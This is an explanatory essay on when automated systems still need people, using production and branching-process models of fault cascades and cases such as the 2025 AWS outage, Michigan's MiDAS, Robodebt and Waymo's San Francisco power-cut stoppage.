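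Machines are much easier to run unattended when they work side by side instead of in a line. Suppose ten machines each stop once in 1,000 minutes on average, and they run through an eight-hour night with nobody there to restart them. If each makes complete parts by itself, the other nine keep running when one stops, and together they produce about 79% of what they could. If the ten form a line without buffers, the first stop halts them all, and they produce about 21%. Machine tools often work side by side. Each takes a piece of metal from a rack and cuts it for minutes or hours, so it also handles far fewer parts in a night than an assembly machine.

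Chip factories use a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. Overhead vehicles carry wafers in sealed boxes between hundreds of machines, and several machines can usually do the same step. When one machine stops, its wafers can wait or go to another. This takes a lot of stock and expensive duplicate equipment, and technicians still maintain the machines.

Long assembly lines are harder to run unattended. In 2024, Lei Jun, the founder of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, presented a phone factory in Beijing that he said could run around the clock without production workers. Xiaomi designs the phones and much of the equipment, so it can change either if a step keeps causing trouble. The claims about both FANUC and Xiaomi come mainly from the companies, and a factory with no production workers may still have technicians nearby. Even so, the two examples suggest that unattended production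 is possible in principle. It depends on uniform parts, machines that rarely stop, and enough stock or duplicate equipment to keep a stop from spreading.

### When losing a step costs more than automating it gained

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which every task has to go right for the product to have its full value. He named his theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs 50 tasks and workers do each one correctly 99% of the time, only about 61% of the products will be free of mistakes.

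This can also be a reason to automate some of the tasks. In *O-Ring Automation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out that a worker who no longer has to do one task can spend more time on the others and do them better. The company gets that benefit only if it keeps the worker.

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, NBER, November 2026) uses a more flexible model of "weak links", in which a parameter, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 nothing can make up for a missing task, so output falls in proportion to the weakest one, as on a line without buffers. At higher values, other tasks can compensate to some degree.

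We can use their production function to work out what happens when one task changes and everything else stays fixed. Let *s* be the task's share of the total value of production and *x* its productivity compared with normal. Output compared with normal is then:

[(1 − *s*) + *s* · *x*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table gives the results for a task with a share of just 1%.

| σ | Change in output if the task becomes ten times less productive | Change in output if the task becomes ten times more productive |
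|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −68% | +0.3% |
| 0.3 | −39% | +0.4% |
| 0.5 | −8% | +0.9% |

Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft uses a baseline of σ = 0.3. At that value, a tenfold improvement in the task raises output by 0.4%, and even an infinite improvement would raise it little more. A tenfold deterioration lowers output by 39%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise concludes that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm.

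The comparison depends on how well people can do the task when the automation fails. If they can still work at their old speed, the company loses only the 0.4% it had gained. The large loss occurs only if productivity falls far below the old manual level, perhaps because the people have left or no longer know how to do the work. If every failure reduced productivity on the task to a tenth of that level, about four days of failure a year would cancel the whole gain in output. This calculation leaves out the wages the company saves, which may well be the main reason for automating.

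The size of σ matters a lot but is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti rely mostly on studies of how easily machines can replace labour across whole industries. One survey of these studies argues for an average of 0.3, while two recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on σ. They also note that computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, although computing power has grown enormously, as expected if σ is below 1. These figures describe industries over many years, but σ is probably much closer to zero within one factory over an hour, since a welder cannot make up for a missing windscreen.

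The formula also assumes that nobody moves to the failing task. If a company could immediately shift workers and equipment to it in the best proportions, the same tenfold deterioration at σ = 0.3 would lower output by about 5% instead of 39%. People who can leave one job to help with another are therefore very valuable in the model, as they are on a stopped Toyota line.

The model is not an argument against automation, which has clearly produced large gains over decades, even if each task contributes little and the failure of any one can be expensive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because they measured how much work had been automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic.

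### Delta's workaround

An airliner cannot leave until someone has calculated its weight and balance, which determine whether it is too heavy, whether the crew has loaded it properly and what settings the pilots need for take-off. Delta Air Lines automates this calculation, and the automation failed on 22 November 2026, the Sunday before Thanksgiving.

Delta plans how to load its aircraft at its Atlanta headquarters, using software called the Automated Load Instruction System, according to CP24's *Delta Air Lines says system issue that delayed flights nationwide has been resolved* (2026). On the morning of the delays, an employee in Boston told a pilot by radio that the crew could not load the aircraft because the usual worksheet was missing. The crew was counting the bags by hand, which a ramp worker compared to "the good old days," and would write a report for the pilots.

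The manual method was slow. By 5:15 that afternoon, more than half of Delta's flights that day, over 1,600, had been late (Ryan, 2026, *Delta Weight-and-Balance Outage Delays More Than 1,600 Flights*). But the airline had cancelled only 2% of its flights. It blamed the failure for about 70% of the delays and cancellations. *Delta operations stabilize at Atlanta airport after weight-and-balance system outage* (WSB-TV, 2026) reports that cancellations fell from 144 on Sunday to 43 on Monday. The aviation analyst John Nance told the station that dispatchers and load planners train to do the calculation by hand, and that he did not think the failure had made flying less safe.

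Such a workaround kept output from falling as far as it otherwise would have. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this is closer to keeping *x* from falling to zero than to raising σ, because σ describes how well one task can make up for a different one, and Delta's staff did the same task in another way. The model also assumes that people never take back a task once a machine has taken it over. That is reasonable over decades, but Delta's employees did take a task back that Sunday.

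Delta could fall back on manual work partly because people still load its aircraft. Employees who were already beside the bags counted them, and others knew how to calculate weight and balance from the count. If the airline had also automated the loading and stopped training people to do the calculation, the same software failure would probably have grounded many more aircraft.

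## Why do faults spread further when nobody stops them locally?

When one station stops a production line, the other stations have to wait, but they still work and can restart once someone clears the jam. In a cascade, the first fault causes others, each of which needs its own repair and may cause more before anyone gets to it. The simplest way to estimate how far a cascade spreads is to use a *branching process*, a model mathematicians first used in the nineteenth century to study how family names die out. Epidemiologists apply the same model to infections, and their reproduction number corresponds to λ, the average number of further faults that each fault directly causes.

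### The branching model

Suppose an unhandled fault causes *m* further faults on average. People absorb a share *a* of these, and the rest spread in turn, so the spread ratio is:

λ = *m*(1 − *a*)

One fault that escapes correction leads to λ others that escape, on average. Those lead to λ² more, then λ³, and so on. If λ is below 1, the numbers shrink at each step, and the expected total, including the original fault, is:

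1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)

In a hypothetical warehouse, robots rely on stock records. A wrong record sends a robot to the wrong shelf, and what it does there makes other records wrong. With *m* set to 1.2, the table shows what happens as the staff correct a smaller share of the errors. Its last two columns also assume that the number of further faults follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when a fault has many small, independent chances to cause another.

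| Share absorbed | λ | Average total faults | Cascades that end with the original fault | Cascades that reach 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 55% | fewer than 1 in 10 million |
| 25% | 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 17.5% | 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |

The total depends on the gap between λ and 1, so the damage from a given drop in the share of faults absorbed depends on where that share started. A drop of 7.5 percentage points from 50% raises the average total from 2.5 to about 3.2, while the same drop from 25% raises it from 10 to 100. So a manager who has cut staff once without much harm can't assume that a second cut of the same size will be as safe.

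If nobody corrects anything, λ is 1.2 and the formula for the total no longer applies. Let *q* be the probability that a cascade dies out. A cascade dies out only if every fault that the original one causes directly starts a branch that also dies out. Under the Poisson assumption this gives *q* = e^(λ(*q* − 1)), and for λ = 1.2 the solution below 1 is about 0.69. The other 31% of cascades grow without limit, which in practice means until nearly every record is wrong or someone shuts the warehouse down. The company might not find this out immediately, because about one time in three, the first three faults after the staff left would all die out by themselves.

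λ equals 1, the threshold, when people correct a share of 1 − 1/*m* of the faults. This share is about 17% when *m* is 1.2 and 67% when *m* is 3. If *m* is below 1, there is no threshold, and removing people does much less damage. With *m* at 0.5, the average total is 1.3 faults if people correct half of them and 2 if they correct none.

Engineers can also lower *m*, for example by adding slack or by having software check a record before a robot acts on it. Halving *m* from 1.2 to 0.6 has the same effect on λ as having staff correct half the faults.

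### Why averages mislead near the threshold

When λ is 0.99, the average cascade has 100 faults, but about half of all cascades have only one or two. A few very large ones account for most of the average. At exactly λ = 1, a cascade of at least 10,000 faults is only about ten times rarer than one of at least 100. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*. At λ = 0.6, the probabilities fall exponentially, and cascades that large practically never happen.

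A typical cascade has one or two faults at all three values of λ in the table. An operation can therefore move close to the threshold while its ordinary days hardly change, which makes λ hard to estimate from a short record.

The model makes the strong assumptions that all faults are alike and independent, that there are always more things that can fail, and that staff absorb a constant share of faults. But staff have limited time. A team that can correct ten records an hour may catch nearly everything in a small cascade and hardly anything in a large one. Once the team is saturated, λ rises towards *m*. If *m* is above 1, a cascade that has outgrown the team may keep growing, even though the same team handles small ones easily.

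### Testing the model on blackouts

Power grids are a good place to test the model because utilities record when each transmission line fails. When a line disconnects, its power immediately flows through other lines. If this overloads them, protective equipment may disconnect them too. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and David Newman use the branching process as a deliberately simple description of these cascades.

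*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004) analysed 427 North American blackouts over 15 years. Large blackouts were much more common than they would be if probability fell exponentially with size. The distribution was closer to a power law, which the branching model predicts near λ = 1. This is only indirect evidence for the model, since other processes can produce similar distributions and a sample of 427 contains few very large blackouts. The size of a blackout also depends on how many customers each failed line was serving, which the model leaves out.

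Dobson tested the model more directly in *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages* (2012). He used about a decade of line outages from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the American north-west. He grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, then split each cascade into rounds wherever more than a minute passed between outages. He estimated λ by dividing the number of outages in one round by the number in the round before.

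Each outage in the first round led to well under 0.5 further outages on average. That average was considerably higher in later rounds but still below 1. With a separate λ for each round, the model matched the observed number of outages per cascade well.

A single λ, the average number of further outages each outage causes, would not have been enough, because a model fitted to the average cascade size can still badly underestimate the risk of a large blackout. If each initial outage causes 0.2 further outages on average and each later outage causes 0.7, the average total is about 1.7, including the initial outage. A constant λ of 0.4 gives the same average, but makes cascades of 20 or more outages over fifty times rarer.

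The increase in spread has at least two possible explanations. Each outage may weaken the grid, so that the next one does more harm. Or the cascades that last long enough to have later rounds may mostly happen on days when the grid was already under strain. The timing rule may also exaggerate the spread, because if a storm brings down two lines ten minutes apart, the method counts the second outage as a result of the first.

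None of this measures how many faults people stop. Outages can follow each other too quickly for operators to respond, and the data do not distinguish cascades that operators stopped from those that ended by themselves. The grid research supports the model's account of how faults spread, except that λ changes during a cascade. It does not show how removing a utility's operators would affect λ.

### When suppressing small failures makes large ones more likely

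Some of the same researchers also found that absorption could backfire. In *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), Carreras, Lynch, Newman and colleagues simulated a grid over many years. In the simulation, demand grows slowly, random events disconnect lines, and overloaded lines may then fail too. After each blackout, the utility strengthens the lines involved.

The researchers then changed the rules so that overloads caused outages only if they affected some minimum number of lines. This roughly represents operators who can deal with a few overloaded lines at once but not many. Small blackouts became less frequent, as expected, but large ones became more frequent.

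Small blackouts had prompted the utility to strengthen its lines. When blackouts became less frequent, the utility upgraded them less while demand kept growing, so the grid ran closer to its limits. When many lines eventually overloaded together, the operators could not cope. Forests can behave similarly if firefighters put out every small fire and dead wood builds up.

This result holds only if the load keeps growing, the utility invests in response to blackouts rather than near misses, and the operators are much better at stopping small failures than large ones. It held for some but not all of the measures the researchers tried. They also used simplified networks, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs in real grids.

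These conditions apply to many workplaces. If workers quietly correct the same fault every day, their managers may not learn that a machine needs replacing. This is another reason for Toyota's team leaders to look for the cause of each problem.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its services in Northern Virginia began to fail, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. AWS explained what happened in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

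The trouble started with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS has hundreds of thousands of DNS records for services like this and uses software to keep them current. A program called the planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

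1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the planner wrote many newer plans. Another enactor applied the latest of them and started a clean-up that deletes old plans.
3. The delayed enactor did not repeat its check, so it replaced the latest plan with its own outdated one.
4. The clean-up deleted the outdated plan, which was now the one in use. This removed every address for the database in that region and left the software in a state where no enactor could apply another plan.

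The automation could not repair the empty record. Engineers began investigating immediately and identified the problem within 50 minutes. After some temporary repairs, they had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the problem began.

Restoring the database did not end the outage, because other faults had developed in the meantime. AWS also rents out virtual servers, and the software that manages the underlying machines needs the database to renew a "lease" with each machine every few minutes. Many leases had expired while the database was down. When it returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out. Each failed attempt added more work to the queue, leaving the software saturated and unable to make progress.

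AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines to clear the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

This left a backlog in the system that connects new virtual servers to the network. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their connections were ready, so they took working equipment out of service, then returned it after the next successful check. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which then removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off automatic removal, and the healthy equipment came back into use. They left automatic removal off until the afternoon.

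The lack of human judgement does not explain how the outage began. Nobody could sensibly approve every change to hundreds of thousands of records, and the conflict between the enactors depended on precise timing. A second automatic check immediately before each change would probably have prevented it. Perrow's warning about redundancy applies well here because the conflict arose between duplicate programs that AWS had installed to make the system more resilient.

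The fault spread mostly because of coupling. Every program that needed to open a new connection to the database through its regional address failed at once. An average value of *m* is not much use here, because most faults in the same software presumably do no harm, while this one disabled a component that many others depended on. The damage was smaller where the coupling was looser. Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies.

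People had more influence on how long the outage lasted. After the database returned, engineers took almost two hours to find a remedy that worked for the leases, and a rehearsed procedure might well have shortened that time. AWS has since promised to test that recovery process regularly. It also switched off its DNS automation for DynamoDB worldwide until it could fix the defect, so it could evidently manage without the automation for a while.

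The engineers limited requests, cleared queues and disabled a safety mechanism that was making things worse. They were judging the system as a whole rather than overseeing individual operations. The case shows the value of people who understand the automation well enough to override it, but it is weak evidence for having someone check each step.

### The FAA ground stop of November 2026

On Friday, 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the country. The problem appeared at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic resumed at 8:15, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001. CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) reports that it disrupted more than 18,000 flights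 and 1.5 million passengers.

The ground stop began at a radio communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing old equipment and copper lines. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports FAA administrator Bryan Bedford's account to Congress. Technicians tried and failed to install a new router, a device that directs data through a network, on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, the router still had trouble configuring itself because of a fault in the main fibre-optic line, but a technician "forced it through", in Bedford's words. ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) adds that the technician did not know about the fault.

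The installation set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, with about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026). That is only 200 to 250 a second, but it overwhelmed older equipment elsewhere in the network. Of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude, 17 began to have intermittent problems with radar and communications. The problems affected both the main and backup lines, so the backups did not protect the centres.

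Officials then halted departures. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, in *Inside the FAA's Communication Breakdown*, quote the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, as saying "we shut down the airspace" for safety. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. A router that technicians had installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned. As a precaution, the FAA disabled the relevant broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

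The organisations involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the recent change from copper to fibre made worse. HPE, which supplied the new device, told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. Duffy blames L3Harris for the configuration and for monitoring the network inadequately. Bedford has cited both a bad installation and a design flaw that nobody noticed until three elements combined. The bad installation is only a preliminary finding, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026), and the Department of Transportation has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris.

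These explanations are partly compatible. An incompatibility in the network may have gone unnoticed until an unusual installation exposed it. The government has said that 68 similar devices caused no problems, which suggests the combination was rare, but the malfunction in Texas makes it less likely that El Dorado was unique.

The technician was working where the failure began, which is where operation-level oversight would put human judgement. He could have stopped, but he lacked a crucial piece of information. If he had abandoned the installation, as his colleagues did in October, he would probably have prevented the failure that day, but the incompatibility would have remained for someone else to trigger.

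A second person overseeing the work might have helped. In a Senate hearing covered by ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), Senator Tammy Duckworth told Duffy that the FAA should supervise contractors "every step of the way". Duffy agreed that the FAA's oversight had fallen short and said people with the right skills were hard to find. A supervisor who knew about the fibre fault could have told the technician to wait, but one who did not know might have made the same decision as the technician. Neither would have been likely to spot an incompatibility that L3Harris says it had missed through years of testing. Poor oversight plausibly contributed to the failure, but the evidence so far does not establish that more oversight would have prevented it.

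A mistake at one site affected most of the country because the same network linked El Dorado to distant control centres, and nothing cut off the flood before it reached them. Unlike the earlier steps, the ground stop was a deliberate choice. The FAA accepted thousands of cancellations to avoid directing aircraft with unreliable radar and radio, which kept a communications failure from becoming a more dangerous one. With better monitoring, L3Harris might have found and blocked the two sites much sooner, perhaps before the FAA had to make that choice.

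## What changes when one rule or one control room replaces many local judgements?

The AWS outage grew because one fault caused the next. Automation can also cause many failures at once without a chain like that. If one program makes the decisions many people used to make, a mistake in the program can affect all of those decisions. If a few remote helpers replace people on site, an event that disrupts every machine at once can leave most of them waiting for help.

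### The same average error, a different risk

Suppose 100 officers each decide 100 benefit claims a year. Each has a 2% chance of misreading a new rule, independently of the others, and an officer who misreads it gets every claim wrong. On average, two officers will misread it and get 200 of the 10,000 claims wrong. The chance that ten or more misread it is about 1 in 30,000.

A program with the same 2% chance of containing the mistake also makes 200 wrong decisions on average. But it has a 98% chance of making none and a 2% chance of making 10,000, which is the simplest form of common-cause failure.

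Real officers share a manual and often a trainer, so they are not fully independent. A badly written manual can mislead most of them. A program's mistake, meanwhile, may affect only some kinds of claim. Most real cases therefore fall between the two extremes.

The errors are also discovered differently. If two officers out of 100 misread the rule, similar claims get different results, and a claimant or a colleague may notice. If the program misreads it, similar claims all get the same wrong result, so comparing decisions won't reveal the mistake. But an auditor who carefully checks just one of those decisions against the law will find it. A random sample of ten of the officers' decisions would include a wrong one only about 18% of the time.

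### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran "without human backup" from October 2013 to August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007. The newspaper Northern Express describes one claimant who had to report her part-time pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment for each week. Her employer had reported what she actually earned each week, and MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

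The agency later reviewed its findings, and the Small Business Association of Michigan (SBAM) gives the final results. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, and 44% of the 22,589 cases that MiDAS had started and the agency had then referred to an investigator. The 93% error rate in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) came from an earlier stage, when the agency had reviewed only 22,427 of the automated cases (Associated Press, 2017).

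The investigators may not be the reason the error rate was half as high in their cases, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Nothing suggests that the agency chose cases for investigation at random. If it referred the ones with better evidence, fewer of those findings would have been wrong whatever the investigators did. Error rates seem to have varied a lot even among the automated cases. If the first 22,427 are part of the final 40,195, the agency must have reversed only about 75% of the rest.

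The comparison could also understate what the investigators achieved, because it covers only cases that ended in a finding of fraud. Suppose MiDAS flagged 1,000 people and 850 of them were innocent. If investigators confirmed all 150 real frauds and 44% of their fraud findings were wrong, they would have wrongly found fraud in about 118 cases and cleared the other 732, or 86% of the innocent people. So we can't tell from the published rates whether investigators caught most of the false accusations or hardly any.

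Whatever the true effect, 44% is a high error rate for decisions that people took part in. Partial results from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) suggest one reason. By May of that year, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, it had averaged the claimant's quarterly wages. Averaging makes someone who earned a whole quarter's wages in one month look as if they had worked all three months. Investigators who started from such figures could easily repeat the program's error, much as the Patriot operators relied on the radar's incorrect signals.

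### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its Department of Human Services had for years compared the income benefit recipients declared with what employers reported to the tax office. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), which reproduces part of the later public inquiry's report, a discrepancy used to be only a starting point. Each year the department selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, and a compliance officer checked each one for relevant information.

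The Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, largely replaced this check with income averaging. Averaging spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 from July to December, then stops work and claims a student benefit from January to June. He truthfully reports no income in those 13 fortnights. Averaging gives him A$1,000 in each of them, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000 and to owe money. Almost exactly this happened to a former student quoted in The Conversation.

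Averaging gives roughly the right answer for people with a steady income, but it fails for those whose income varies, who are common among people who need benefits. In 2014, about 53% of casual workers had pay that changed from one pay period to the next, according to official figures cited by The Conversation. An officer looking at the student's file might have noticed that he had left his job. Under Robodebt, the student had to correct the record himself, and debt collectors pursued people who did not respond.

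The number of cases rose sharply. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That is over 90,000 people a year, compared with 20,000 manual reviews a year, not all of which would have led to a debt. Many of the additional cases presumably involved discrepancies that the department had previously thought too small to be worth an officer's time.

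The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, set up in 2022, found that the department's use of averaging was unlawful and produced inaccurate results. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

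The lack of a manual check was only part of the problem. The commission also heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. If the department had kept its officers but told them to average incomes, they would have made the same mistake more slowly. The old check was valuable because an officer could look for evidence outside the tax data.

### Correcting a mistake everywhere at once

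One advantage of a central rule is that a single mistake needs only a single correction. To correct the two officers who misread the rule, a manager first has to find out which two they are, and the next new rule may confuse two others. In the example, the program and the officers make the same number of errors on average if both mistakes last equally long. If the department corrects the program's mistake ten times sooner, the program will make only a tenth as many errors.

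Michigan stopped the automatic decisions all at once in August 2015, after almost two years. Australia took longer to stop its scheme. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from the country's financial regulator, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019.

The error was not hard to find in those years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal had rejected averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme stayed in place. Each ruling helped one person, but the department treated it as a separate case and did not fix the cause.

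Changing a rule also does nothing for people it has already harmed. Michigan did not finish reviewing its old cases until August 2017, when the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. A central mistake can do less harm than scattered ones, but only if the organisation accepts that it is wrong. A central mistake also sends everyone it harms to the same appeals office at about the same time, and an office staffed for 200 appeals a year cannot handle 10,000.

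### The arithmetic of remote help

Driverless cars create this kind of queue when they all need help at the same time. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and four remote helpers. Each car requests help every ten hours on average, and each request takes a minute to answer. The helpers can answer 240 requests an hour and receive 100, so they are idle more than half the time. As long as the cars need help independently of one another, they will almost never make more than 240 requests in an hour.

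Then a power cut darkens traffic lights across the city, and each moving car requests help every ten minutes. Requests initially arrive at 6,000 an hour, and the queue grows by 5,760 an hour. Its growth soon slows because waiting cars don't make new requests. About 600 cars are waiting after ten minutes and about 900 after half an hour. The queue levels off at 960 cars, with a wait of about four hours for one minute of help. At that point, the 40 cars still moving make as many requests as the helpers can answer.

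To keep up, the company would need at least 100 helpers, 25 times as many as it has, or it would have to change the software to eliminate 96% of the requests. A fleet with a driver in every car does not have this problem, because each added car brings another driver who can decide what to do at a dark junction. Four people can serve 1,000 cars only because the cars rarely need them at the same time.

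### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, one of several American cities where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area, according to the company's filing to the state's regulator (Waymo, 2026). The software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote helper and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

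Some traffic signals were out by noon, but Waymo saw no notable problems with them for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from its cars rose far above normal, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. This resembles what Woods and Branlat call decompensation, in which performance holds steady until spare capacity runs out.

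Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car apparently could not continue without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary traffic. Some public accounts have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

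*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency, fire and police departments, identifies 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another incident delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because refusing new passengers did not free the cars that were already stuck.

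A second queue formed at the hotline that Waymo runs for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. There had been a warning that June, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline during another emergency without getting an effective response.

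The two accounts differ in places. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved by hand, while the city recorded at least four incidents of emergency workers moving stalled cars. The city also reports that a Waymo was blocking firefighters near the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain every blockage. The city acknowledges that it keeps its records for other purposes and that the effects of the cars can be hard to separate from those of the power cut. The city wants the regulator to require more data and emergency planning, and Waymo says there is no need for new rules, so each has an interest in how people judge the evening.

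Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems right about the backlog, but the software also determined how often the cars requested help. According to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators in March 2026 for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 70 were on duty and helping only San Francisco, and each request took a minute, they could have kept up with a request from each of the 829 cars about every 12 minutes. Requests would exceed that rate only in unusual conditions, which traffic signals going dark across a city could create.

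More helpers might not have cleared the streets quickly either. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might need to free particular cars first. A police officer standing at the junction would probably see the right order, but helpers who treat each car as a separate case may not.

### Making the cars ask less often

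Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so the cars there have more information about why a signal is dark and are less likely to need confirmation. An alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the company can now send instructions directly to its cars during a region-wide outage. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

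The best reply to the queueing argument is that Waymo could send a software update to its whole fleet, whereas a human driver who learns how to handle a junction with dead traffic lights teaches nobody else. Waymo announced the update within days. Its cars had already crossed thousands of these junctions, so eliminating most of the requests seems feasible.

The remedy removes a safeguard, since Waymo introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution". If helpers almost always agreed with the car's decision, little is lost. If they overruled it once in 1,000 crossings, removing the check would have led to about seven wrong decisions on a day with 7,000 crossings, assuming a helper had checked them all. The update also addresses only one known cause of these requests. In an earthquake, the cars might request help for reasons that nobody has yet programmed them to handle.

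Emergency workers will still need to reach a person, and from July 2026 a California law requires operators to let them speak to one within 30 seconds. In March, Waymo's representative would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices directly to the cars' software, although the city's emergency and fire departments had recommended it.

### Fleet stoppages in 2026

Large crowds caused trouble for Waymo again on 4 July 2026. After the fireworks in San Francisco, dozens of its cars were stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In a letter to the state quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), the mayor wrote that the cars had struggled with the crowds and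 traffic even before the fireworks began. They later blocked key streets and trapped public shuttle buses. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches.

It is not clear whether an overload of remote requests contributed that night. The update for power cuts could not have helped, because the lights were working. The incident supports the mayor's view that regulators should test these services in extraordinary as well as typical conditions. It provides little evidence about crashes, on which Waymo reports a much better record than human drivers.

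A stoppage in the Chinese city of Wuhan had a different cause. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis belonging to Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stop in the middle of roads. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. The service had over 1,000 vehicles in the city, according to Caixin Global (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that the cars had lost contact with the company's central computers and that this triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. Several other vehicles then hit stopped robotaxis from behind, but police reported no injuries.

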